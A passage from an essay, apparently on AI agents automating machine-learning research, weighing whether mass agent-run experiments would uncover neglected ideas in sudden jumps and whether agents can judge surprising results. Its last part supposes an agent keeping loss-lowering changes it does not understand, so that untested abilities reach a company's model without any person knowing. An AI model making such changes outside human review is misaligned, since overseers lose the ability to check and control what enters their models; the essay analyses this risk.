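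More searching could even make the jumps smaller, because agents would find each idea sooner, before hardware had grown enough to make its effect enormous. But if Douglas is right that the transformer was available for two years before anyone put it together, there are probably other good ideas that no one has found yet. The risky period would be the agents' first thorough search, when they might find several years' worth of neglected ideas at once.

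Somebody also has to notice the discovery, and most surprising results in machine learning come from bugs. If one experiment in a hundred goes wrong in a way that looks interesting, those 100,000 experiments would produce about a thousand false alarms for each real discovery. OpenAI's researchers still judge which results to pursue, and none of them could look closely at a thousand results.

Agents can read every log, which no human team could do, and they are already fairly good at checking training runs. But checking a run means looking for known problems. Recognising that an unexpected result matters takes the kind of judgement that METR found weakest. An efficient agent might also stop experiments too early. Researchers discovered grokking because they kept training networks long after the networks seemed to have stopped learning, and an agent told not to waste computing power would have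 ended those runs within hours.

An agent might instead accept an unexpected result without understanding it. If a change lowers the loss, the agent can keep it and move on to the next experiment, and the change may end up in the company's next large model along with hundreds of others. No person would have decided to pursue it or known that it was unusual. If the change also gave the model a broader ability that the company's tests didn't cover, the model's users might be the first to find out.
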